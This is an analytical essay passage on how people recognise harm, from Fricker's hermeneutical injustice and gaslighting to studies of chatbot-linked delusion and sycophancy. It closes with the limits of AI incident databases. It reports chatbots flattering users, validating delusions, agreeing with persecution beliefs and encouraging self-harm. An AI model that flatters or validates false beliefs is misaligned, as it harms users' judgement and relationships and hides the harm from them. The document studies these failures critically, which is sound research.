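Fricker calls the other form hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an experience, because those who go through it have had too little say in shaping the language. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A senior physicist there kept touching her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. Wood developed back and neck pain from the strain, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefits,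 she had to explain why she had left. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim.

Wood then met a group of women who found, as they talked, that they all had similar stories. They planned to speak out publicly but first needed a name for what they were describing. They considered several, including "sexual intimidation", before settling on "sexual harassment".

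Wood knew what the physicist had done and wanted to get away from him, but she had no way of describing his behavior that an official would accept as a good reason to leave a job. Until she met the others, she also couldn't know how common such treatment was. A questionnaire about "sexual harassment" in 1970 would have recorded almost none, because nobody would have known what the words meant.

### Harm under another name

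Even when a word exists, people may not apply it to their own experience. *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape* (Wilson and Miller, 2016) combined 28 studies of 5,917 women who had described an experience that met the researchers' definition of rape. Researchers typically asked each woman about specific acts, such as whether a man had penetrated her without her consent, and then asked whether she had ever been raped or had her choose a label from a list. On average, 60.4 per cent of the women did not call their experience rape (95 per cent confidence interval 55.0 to 65.6). Many called it something milder, such as "miscommunication" or "bad sex".

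Individual studies' results ranged from 27.6 to 88.2 per cent, so the average is not a fixed rate. The study with the lowest figure asked women whether they had been "sexually assaulted" and let them answer "maybe". Two of the highest figures, 82.9 and 87.8 per cent, came from a study that included any unwanted sexual experience with a dating partner. A woman who doesn't call such an experience abuse or assault may be making a reasonable judgement that a researcher doesn't share. But broad definitions don't explain the whole result, because the average was still 56.3 per cent in the 11 samples that limited the definition to penetration or intercourse.

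These women remembered and reported the acts but disagreed with the researchers about what to call them, so the wording of a question matters a great deal. On these figures, a survey that asks only "Have you ever been raped?" will find about 40 of every 100 women who have had such an experience. Wilson and Miller therefore recommend asking about behaviour and leaving out words such as "rape". The national crime survey's cues about grabbing and choking serve a similar purpose.

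Women may also change how they label an experience. In samples of students, an average of 62.7 per cent of women who had been raped did not call it rape, compared with 50.0 per cent in other samples. Wilson and Miller suggest that many women come to see an experience as rape only gradually, and that the students' experiences were probably more recent. But the two figures come from different women, and Wilson and Miller found no long-term studies that followed the same women as their views changed. A woman who uses a milder label may still have been harmed. Studies of whether labelling affects recovery have conflicting results, partly because women more often use the word "rape" for violent attacks, which may themselves be more traumatic.

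Gaslighting makes a person doubt what she remembers as well as what to call it. The philosopher Kate Abramson (2014) describes it as manipulation in which one person tries to make another feel that her perceptions, memories and beliefs are so groundless that she must be crazy. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938). Jack Manningham hides things around the house and tells his wife, Bella, that she has lost them. At night he secretly searches the floor above, and when he lights the lamps there, the gas flame in her room sinks. Bella has noticed this but hardly dares to believe it until a detective listens to her and sees the light change himself.

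Bella had good evidence before the detective arrived, but she could not use it because her husband had destroyed her confidence in her own judgement. Asking such a person whether she is sure may only add to her doubts. It would be more useful to ask what she saw and when, and to check one detail that doesn't depend on her memory. Notes she made at the time can help, although Martin's dated record of his colleagues' behaviour shows that careful notes can also reinforce a false belief.

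Gaslighting is hard to study because recruiting self-described victims misses people who still believe that they are the problem and includes some who use the word loosely. The Claude Code users who felt "gaslit" had good reason to be annoyed when Anthropic implied that they were to blame. But a company can wrongly doubt a complaint without trying to make its customers doubt their sanity.

### Right about the illness and wrong about the cause

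A woman who is sick at night will probably blame the prawns she had for dinner. She knows that she is ill and when it started, which a doctor could learn only by asking her. But some kinds of food poisoning take several days to develop, so the cause may be a chicken sandwich she has forgotten. Being sick gives her no special information about which meal was responsible. To find out, someone would need to test a sample or ask whether other people who ate the prawns fell ill.

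Her mistake is understandable. People look for a cause that came shortly before the effect and seems capable of producing it. This often works, as when someone burns her hand on a pan. It works less well when the effect is slow or has many possible causes, or when a plausible cause is already in the news. After a newspaper reports that a chatbot made someone ill, a reader who has also been unwell may remember his own late-night chats and decide they were the cause. He could be right, but the article that suggested this explanation contains no evidence about his own case.

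Knowing how events turned out changes how their beginning looks, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A man who has discovered that his business partner was stealing may recall a remark from years earlier as an obvious warning, although it meant nothing to him then. He may remember the words accurately and still be wrong to think he should have known. Similarly, someone who believes that a chatbot harmed him may remember its early replies as sinister when they were bland, though he can check this if he has kept the conversation.

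Time can also improve an explanation. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, describes research on male veterans with alcohol problems. Soon after a relapse, the men were likely to blame a stressful day at work or a fight with their spouse. Later, they became more likely to see the relapse as part of a long-standing pattern. The chapter treats this as a gain in perspective, and it may well be. But the men may also have learned to talk about their drinking in the way that treatment programmes encourage, so the change in their accounts doesn't by itself show which explanation was right.

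People can forget events as well as what they meant, as when adults fail to mention maltreatment that appears in their childhood records. An account given soon after an event is therefore usually better evidence of what happened, though a later account may be better evidence of what it meant. Investigators should keep both when they can get them, even if the two conflict. A person who once called an experience harmless and now calls it abuse may have been honest both times.

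### What to take on someone's word

Listeners should normally believe people about how they feel, and about plain events they recently witnessed, unless there is a particular reason for doubt. Starting from suspicion discourages people from reporting and may repeat the injustice Fricker describes.

Research on sexual assault gives some idea of how often people invent such reports. *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports* (2016) combined seven studies in which researchers or their trained helpers reviewed cases reported to the police. The reviewers confirmed 5.2 per cent as false (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.9). The other 94.8 per cent were not all shown to be true, since many cases never produce enough evidence either way. The figure is also of little use for estimating how often people make honest mistakes about cause, which are a more likely problem with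 reports about chatbots than deliberate lies.

Claims about cause, someone else's intentions or how often a harm happens need further evidence, even when the speaker is honest. How much evidence they need depends on how the claim will be used. A charity can offer a frightened caller support on her word alone, because little harm will result if she is mistaken about the cause. A court needs more evidence to order compensation, and so does a developer to decide whether to change a product that millions of people use.

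In a reply to commentators on her essay, published by the National Humanities Center, Vazire suggests that people very close to someone are probably the best judges of that person's traits that are both internal and unflattering, such as insecurity. Strangers and even friends may not see such a trait, and the person has reasons not to see it in themselves.

Medical studies show a similar division, though both sides make mistakes. In a memory clinic, people who knew the patients reported more problems with impulse control, such as irritability and aggression, than the patients did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on mood. *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults* notes that patients may lack insight or want to look better, and that the people around them may exaggerate behaviour they find burdensome. Among adults newly diagnosed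 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the patients reported more severe problems than their parents did. According to *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies*, patients and parents agreed more about hyperactive and impulsive behaviour than about inattention, which is harder to see.

A close witness can also be the person doing the harm. Jack Manningham knew his wife better than the detective did, and would have told anyone who asked that she was losing her mind. It therefore helps to ask more than one person, including someone with nothing to gain from the answer. The Norton chapter reports that the average of two or three acquaintances' ratings is sometimes more accurate than a person's own. Asking more than one person works best when they haven't already agreed on a story. If Martin's sister and an old friend who had never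 met her described the same change in him, starting in the same month, an investigator would have good reason to believe that he had changed, but their accounts alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot was responsible.

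## Can users recognise harm that a chatbot does to them?

Martin's sister noticed that he had stopped answering her calls, but Martin thought he was finally seeing his colleagues clearly. Researchers have looked for evidence of such blind spots by comparing users' reports with relatives' reports, examining how people rate risky conversations, and giving volunteers flattering advice to see how they judged it.

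### Reports from users and from their families

The Human Line Project, the support group that helped to find participants for *DelusionEval*, collected accounts of harm through its website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. One form was for people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their mental health, and another was for those who knew someone affected. The group removed identifying details and passed the accounts to researchers at King's College London, who analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. After discarding duplicates and answers with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Of the second-hand accounts, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

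Pairs of clinicians coded each account for features such as mania or job loss, marking each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Another clinician settled disagreements. The published figures count only features coded as present. Of the 185 accounts, 102 (55.1 per cent) described delusional beliefs, most often that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs. Among the 64 accounts that included how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months.

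The pairs of clinicians agreed about delusions in 70.8 per cent of accounts (kappa 0.52) before the third clinician was involved. It is often unclear from a short written account how firmly someone held a belief, and the clinicians could not ask. Another team might have reached a figure noticeably different from 55.1 per cent.

The two kinds of reporter described very different things.

| Feature coded as present | First-hand accounts (%) | Second-hand accounts (%) |
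|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5 | 84.4 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1 | 60.0 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9 | 47.8 |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8 | 45.6 |
| Intensive use of the chatbot | 14.7 | 31.1 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1 | 4.4 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1 | 1.1 |

The gap was largest for isolation, at 53.9 percentage points, followed by loss of insight, at 37.9 points. Loss of insight means that a person can't tell that something is wrong with their own thinking.

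The researchers suggest that people in a delusional episode often lack the insight to recognise or report it. This is plausible, because someone who believes that an AI has revealed a great truth has no reason to visit the website of a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Those who do write in may be past the worst of their episode. All eight recoveries that the clinicians recorded were in first-hand accounts, while 24 of the 30 cases with continuing symptoms were in second-hand ones.

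The researchers' other explanation is that relatives report worse or more conspicuous cases. Only someone else could have reported the four deaths by suicide, and all 11 divorces were also in second-hand accounts. But hospital admission was about equally common in both groups, as was involuntary admission (8.4 and 8.9 per cent). If the relatives' cases had been much more severe, they should have included more admissions, unless the people most convinced of their delusions also avoided treatment.

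The wording of the forms may also have produced part of the gap. The relatives' form includes the question "Did they isolate themselves or stop engaging in real-world relationships?" and later lists isolation again among harms to tick. Direct questions prompt people to report cases they would not think to mention, as the cues in the national crime survey do. If users had to bring up isolation themselves, the wording could account for much of the gap.

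The questions people are asked can greatly affect the results. The clinicians also found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 54.7 per cent of first-hand accounts and 8.9 per cent of second-hand ones. The relatives' form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so this gap does not show that the relatives were describing people with healthier histories. The questions are a less obvious explanation for the gap in loss of insight, because none on the relatives' form mentions insight. But the form does ask whether the person said that the AI was conscious or alive, and the answers may have led clinicians to infer that insight was missing.

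The two sets of accounts are also about different people. The median age was 30 in the first-hand accounts and 38 in the second-hand ones, and 12 of the 13 people under 18 wrote their own accounts. Users whose husband or wife filled in the form had a relationship that could break down, which isn't true of every user who wrote in. So the gap of 53.9 points doesn't mean that about half of isolated users fail to notice their isolation. To measure that, researchers would need a user and a relative to answer the same questions about the user.

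In some rows of the table, users reported more than relatives did. They more often described the chatbot's part in events, probably because they had read the conversations. Twenty users said that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with one relative or friend. Relatives more often reported intensive use, defined as most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more. Users more often reported compulsive use, which meant that the person had lost control over their use and was neglecting other things or carrying on despite knowing the harm. A wife can see that her husband is still typing at four in the morning, but only he knows that he meant to stop at midnight. This fits Vazire's finding that people are better judges of what they feel than of what would be unflattering to admit.

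The researchers describe their results as preliminary signal detection. A signal is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not by itself show cause or frequency. People chose to report, nobody verified their stories, and every account came from someone who already blamed a chatbot. The 55.1 per cent is therefore a share of these accounts, not an estimate of how many chatbot users become deluded. The accounts also cannot show that a chatbot caused anyone's illness. Many of the harms began between April and September 2025, just after OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across chats. But chatbot use was also growing, and people who found the form when it opened that August may have been describing recent experiences.

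The Human Line Project's chief executive co-wrote the paper, although the King's researchers did the coding and analysis independently. Two of those researchers have funding from OpenAI for other work. Neither connection gives much reason to doubt the difference between users and relatives, which the paper treats cautiously.

### Risky conversations that users liked

An account written months later depends on memory. Sharma and colleagues instead examined the conversations themselves, using about 1.5 million exchanges with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define three kinds of disempowerment: reality distortion (false beliefs), value judgement distortion (letting the assistant decide what is right or important) and action distortion (handing over personal decisions or messages to the assistant).

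In its summary of the research, Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with the example of someone thinking of leaving a job. Claude might give her a wrong idea of which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to give more weight to salary and titles than to the creative work she cares about. Or it might write a cover letter that stresses qualifications she isn't confident in, and she might send it unchanged.

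The researchers mostly rated the potential for these distortions, so a conversation can have a high rating for potential even if the user came to no harm. They compare this potential to a doctor's position. Any doctor could disempower a patient, because doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their illnesses, but whether this happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

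Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as technical questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. An Anthropic model was therefore judging conversations with other Anthropic models. When the team compared Opus with human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a generous test on a four-level scale, because if a person had rated a conversation "mild", Opus could rate it "none", "mild" or "moderate" and still pass. The screening model also wrongly screened out about one in ten of the conversations that should have gone through as moderate or severe.

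Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. These are counts of conversations, and one person may account for many.

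The team also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often returned upset, saying things such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". In the December conversations, the team found no one who recognised that Claude had displaced their values, but this is only weak evidence that Claude never did so.

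Sharma and colleagues studied how users judged risky conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher approval rate than the sample as a whole.

The most likely reason is that users got what they asked for. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom argued with the answer. Someone who asks whether his former girlfriend is a narcissist may find a confident yes more helpful than a suggestion that he consider her side. People may also be more grateful for help with a personal problem than with a spreadsheet, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because it held within each subject. Sharma and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference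 ICML in 2026, also allow that some people may want to defer to someone else.

The ratings are crude evidence about any particular reply. Users rate the whole conversation, so a high rating may reflect a part that carried no risk. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Few users may leave a rating, and Anthropic expects those who do to rate mainly conversations that were unusually good or bad.

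When users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote or taken it to heart, approval fell well below average for value judgement and action distortion. (The rated sample, unlike the December one, contained some of these value judgement cases.) For reality distortion, approval stayed above average, even though these users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them.

Part of this contrast comes from how the team identified the cases. Regret is the main sign in a transcript that an action went against someone's values, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The low ratings for regretted actions therefore follow almost by definition. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because acting on a false belief can be visible without any regret, and nothing in the selection required those users to be pleased.

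Users may also regret an action more readily than a false belief because other people respond to it. If a man sends his former girlfriend a message that sounds nothing like him, she may block him within the hour. A false belief can survive contact with other people, particularly if it explains their reactions. In one group of severe cases, users took workplace encounters, technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude agreed. Most of the reality distortion the team examined worsened during the conversation, while the other two kinds usually stayed the same.

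### What flattery does to ordinary users

Neither the families' accounts nor the ratings can show that a chatbot changed anyone. To show that, researchers need to randomly assign people to different replies, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues did in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

They first checked how common flattery was. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They gave these posts to 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

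The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One of these two experiments also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like. In the other, the team told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all the replies. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the team had set up to be either flattering or critical.

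Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference, in points, between those who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, named source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
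| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own quarrels with the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. This comparison was exploratory, not planned as a main test, but it measures what people wrote, whereas the first two results rely on how they rated themselves.

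Participants preferred and trusted the advice that made them less willing to apologise. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. In the experiment that varied who the advice was said to come from, flattery most affected the people who thought their adviser more objective.

Flattery influenced participants by about the same amount whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply, although those who thought it was human trusted it more and rated its quality higher. After checking participants' age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. The Human Line Project's accounts concern people whose lives were severely disrupted, but Cheng and colleagues found a milder effect among ordinary adults after a single exchange.

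Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the preference is a difference between the average ratings of two groups, not a choice anyone made between flattery and criticism. But people normally use chatbots in the same way, reading the answer they get without a blunter version to compare it with.

The experiments also didn't include a neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Critical replies may have caused some of the difference by persuading people to apologise when they otherwise wouldn't have. Cheng and colleagues say that readers often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

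It is also less clear that flattery made people's judgement worse in the live chats. The imagined quarrels came from posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they prompted people to recall ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them. Some participants may therefore have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions immediately after one conversation, and did not test whether participants later made up with the other person or whether months of such advice would have a larger effect.

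### When the harm becomes visible

People notice a fault soonest when it stops them getting what they wanted. A programmer whose tool keeps forgetting instructions will know within minutes. Some psychological harms may also be obvious to the user, such as reading a reply that encourages self-injury or being unable to stop typing. The first-hand accounts suggest that users notice these harms more than their families do, but people wrote the accounts afterwards, and the accounts do not show how soon anyone noticed.

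Users tend to recognise other harms only after something happens outside the chat, such as someone reacting badly to a message Claude wrote for them. Relatives who still see the user may be the first to notice withdrawal, very long hours at the screen and strange beliefs, but they may not know that a chatbot is involved. Someone who never gets an apology after a quarrel may also not know that the other person asked an AI for advice.

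A thumbs-up button records a user's opinion during or soon after a conversation. It can help a developer find the harms that users notice immediately, and it does much less for the others. It could even direct attention away from them. Suppose that users rate a million conversations and approve of 80 per cent. A thousand of the million are risky, and users approve of 85 per cent of those. The 200,000 conversations that users disliked would then contain

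1,000 × 0.15 = 150

of the risky ones. If a safety team chose 200,000 conversations at random, it would expect to find 200. The team that read only complaints would do worse than one that ignored the ratings completely. This would be true whenever users like risky conversations more than average, whatever the exact figures.

The GPT-4o update suggests that training on the ratings is more dangerous than using them to search for faults. Instead of using raw clicks, developers often train a chatbot on scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting from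 more replies barely changed the share of selected replies that were disempowering. The preference model did not encourage such replies as strongly as users' clicks might have, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and another model graded the replies inconsistently, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

A developer might get better information by asking users to rate a conversation again a week later. By then, a user who had sent a bad message would probably know how it had gone. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant periodically check in with its users. But users who still hold a false belief would probably approve of the conversation again.

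Anthropic also wants to teach users to recognise when they are handing over their judgement, and Cheng and colleagues propose warnings about flattery. A notice saying only "this is an AI" seems unlikely to help much, since participants who knew that were no less affected. A warning that explains how chatbots flatter people might work better, but the experiments did not test one.

Wilson and Miller recommend that surveys about rape ask about behaviour. Such questions may also identify harm from a chatbot better than asking people what they think of it. Martin would sincerely deny that the chatbot had harmed him, but he could still say accurately how many hours he had slept and when he had last spoken to his sister.

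## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

Martin's sister might want a public record of what happened to him so that other families could recognise the pattern. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but she would need to attach a source, usually a news article, and no journalist has written about Martin. If she posted his story on social media and submitted the post, an editor would have to decide whether three months of agreeable replies count as an incident.

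### How an event gets into a database

Researchers often combine three public databases. In one of them, the AI Incident Database, people find most of the incidents and do all of the final screening. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the database's founders took inspiration from a catalogue of software security flaws and wanted to make similar incidents less likely to recur. Contributors send in news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. By mid-2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, about twice as many as in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by then, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit things they happen to read, so the contents depend heavily on the reading habits of a small group.

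According to its guide, editors of the AI Incident Database should look for a specific event that would not have happened without AI and that caused more than ordinary friction. A later lawsuit about the same event does not count as a new incident. These rules keep the entries distinct but exclude a lot. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog of "issues" left in the review queue because they did not meet the criteria. Martin's case could easily end up there, because nobody can show that it would not have happened without the chatbot.

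The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A news service supplies the articles in clusters, each about a single event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an injury or a violation of human rights. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a death that returns to the news when the family sues may get a second entry.

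The third database is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Like the AI Incident Database, it collects individual incidents directly instead of clustering news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases in September 2026. Removing duplicates and stories in which no harm had occurred left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, with AIAAIC probably supplying about half. The other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

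Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a database. Someone must detect the harm (detection), recognise that AI played a part (attribution), and create a record that survives (recording). The record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure), and the database must pick up that report (capture). The event must also fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

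Martin's case could fail at almost any of these, starting with detection, since he doesn't think anything is wrong. In November 2024, by contrast, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student who was asking about the problems of ageing adults to "please die". The student could see at once that something had gone wrong and that a chatbot was responsible. He had the message to show, and he told a television network.

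Some made-up numbers show how much the filters can remove together. If half of all events pass each filter, and passing one has no effect on the chance of passing the next, the share that reaches the database is

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Nobody has measured the real pass rates. The filters are also unlikely to be independent, because whatever helps an event through one tends to help it through the others. A death leaves official records, attracts journalists and clearly counts as harm. Suppose that 10,000 harms occur. A thousand of them are sudden and dramatic, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, and the other 9,000 are slow, with a 40 per cent chance. The number that reaches the database is

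1,000 × 0.9⁶ + 9,000 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 531 + 37 = 568.

In this example, dramatic events make up a tenth of the harms but more than nine-tenths of the database entries. A reader who treated the database as a representative sample would conclude that slow harms are rare.

Mengesha and colleagues say that databases are also more likely to record harm to individual English speakers who are able to complain. They imagine an event that databases would probably miss, in which a credit-scoring system penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No journalist covers it, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having described the pattern.

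### Counting conversations about self-harm

To try out their method, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States fail people who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, counting the conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or doesn't discourage them. They used a language model to search two of the databases for matching entries from 2024 and 2025, and inspected the matches themselves. They also estimated the true numbers from other sources.

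| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

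Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, three described safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies. Three more were composite narratives, which describe a general pattern. One of these covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

The language model also estimated how many separate harms each entry covered. Its estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite narratives accounted for almost all of the increase. A researcher could therefore report six cases or a hundred thousand from the same 12 entries, depending on how she treated those two narratives.

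The OECD monitor had six times as many matching entries as the AI Incident Database but half as many distinct cases. Its 77 entries for 2025 covered three cases, with four harms between them. Comparing raw totals would therefore overstate how much the monitor found.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on the true number of harms, because most harms probably never pass the filters. They accept that databases sometimes count an event twice, but expect under-reporting to outweigh this. However, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and each allegation that turned out to be false would lower the bound by one. The count for a recent year may also rise as late reports come in.

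The estimates in the table suggest how far below the truth the bound may be. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same share applies to all chatbots, which they estimate had 243 million weekly users in the United States by December 2025. Counting one conversation per person, that gives

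243,000,000 × 0.0015 ≈ 365,000 conversations a week.

Using OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that about 8 per cent of responses were bad by then, or 29,000 a week, down from about 60 per cent earlier in 2025. Their monthly estimates add up to 4 million bad responses for the year.

The estimate of 4 million conversations includes every one in which a chatbot responded badly, whatever happened afterwards, while the six cases in the database mostly involve a death, an injury or a crisis. The estimate may be too high, because OpenAI's results came from conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots may do better in ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots could be better or worse than OpenAI's.

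The entries and the estimates also suggest different trends in harm. The number of entries about individual people in the AI Incident Database tripled, which suggests growing danger. According to the estimates, the number of relevant conversations also tripled, but the share that went badly fell from about 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. Chatbots may therefore have become safer per conversation even as total harm rose. Mengesha and colleagues give this conclusion a probability of only 58.6 per cent, after allowing for errors in their estimates. They give a 9.8 per cent probability that both use and harm per conversation were rising, and consider the rest too uncertain to classify. They also say that measuring harm this private requires surveys and company data, because incident reports can't capture enough of it.

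### Which harms fill the records

Children are among the people least able to report harm themselves. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 public incidents in which an AI system had harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently coded the harms in each incident and the failure most directly responsible, then settled their disagreements.

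| Main failure | Incidents | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59 |
| Misuse | 297 | 22 |
| The model's own behaviour, such as unreliability or invented facts | 196 | 15 |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4 |

The most common type was "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), which means using a system in a way that doesn't suit the setting or the child's age. Another 146 incidents involved products that encouraged people to rely on them too much or to treat them as human.

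Jiao and colleagues argue that common safety tests would miss most of these failures because the tests examine a model's replies one at a time. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so a safety feature aimed at its users could not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. Companion apps add the gradual harms that Ibrahim and colleagues described.

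The evidence that tests would miss these failures is indirect, because Jiao and colleagues did not check whether the systems in their incidents had passed any benchmark. Their two coders agreed only moderately about failures, scoring 0.67 on a measure interpreted much like kappa. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coding also records only one main failure per incident, although several may have contributed.

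It can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the setting where it is used. Jiao and colleagues blame the setting in the case of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But according to an incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce, an outside group found this kind of problem in 2023 by testing the chatbot with messages from supposed minors. Snap could have run the same test before release. The incidents are a good reason to design tests around the user's age and circumstances, but they don't show that testing can't find such faults.

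Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, about a third. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. Fake nudes may do more harm than dependence on chatbots, or they may just be easier to report. A parent can show a fake nude to the police, but when a child slowly stops seeing her friends, there is no single event for a newspaper to cover. Jiao and colleagues warn that slow harms such as dependence and subtle persuasion are probably under-counted, and that their figures describe what gets reported.

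They also admit that the collection contains no child's own account. Every incident came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a company. A girl who felt worse after months of using a companion app would appear only if an adult noticed, blamed the app and made the story public. She might have described the experience quite differently from the adult.

The same preference for severe events appears in news about chatbots and mental health. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News in English and French for reports of people who had suffered a crisis after using a chatbot. The 71 articles they found covered 36 cases and were all published between September 2025 and January 2026. Two coders recorded what each article reported but did not check whether the reports were true.

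Of the 61 articles whose outcome could be coded, 35 described a suicide and 12 an admission to a psychiatric hospital. Nineteen of the 21 articles about people under 18 described a death. These are counts of articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. Even so, suicide was much less common in first-hand and family reports. Only four of the 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected mentioned one.

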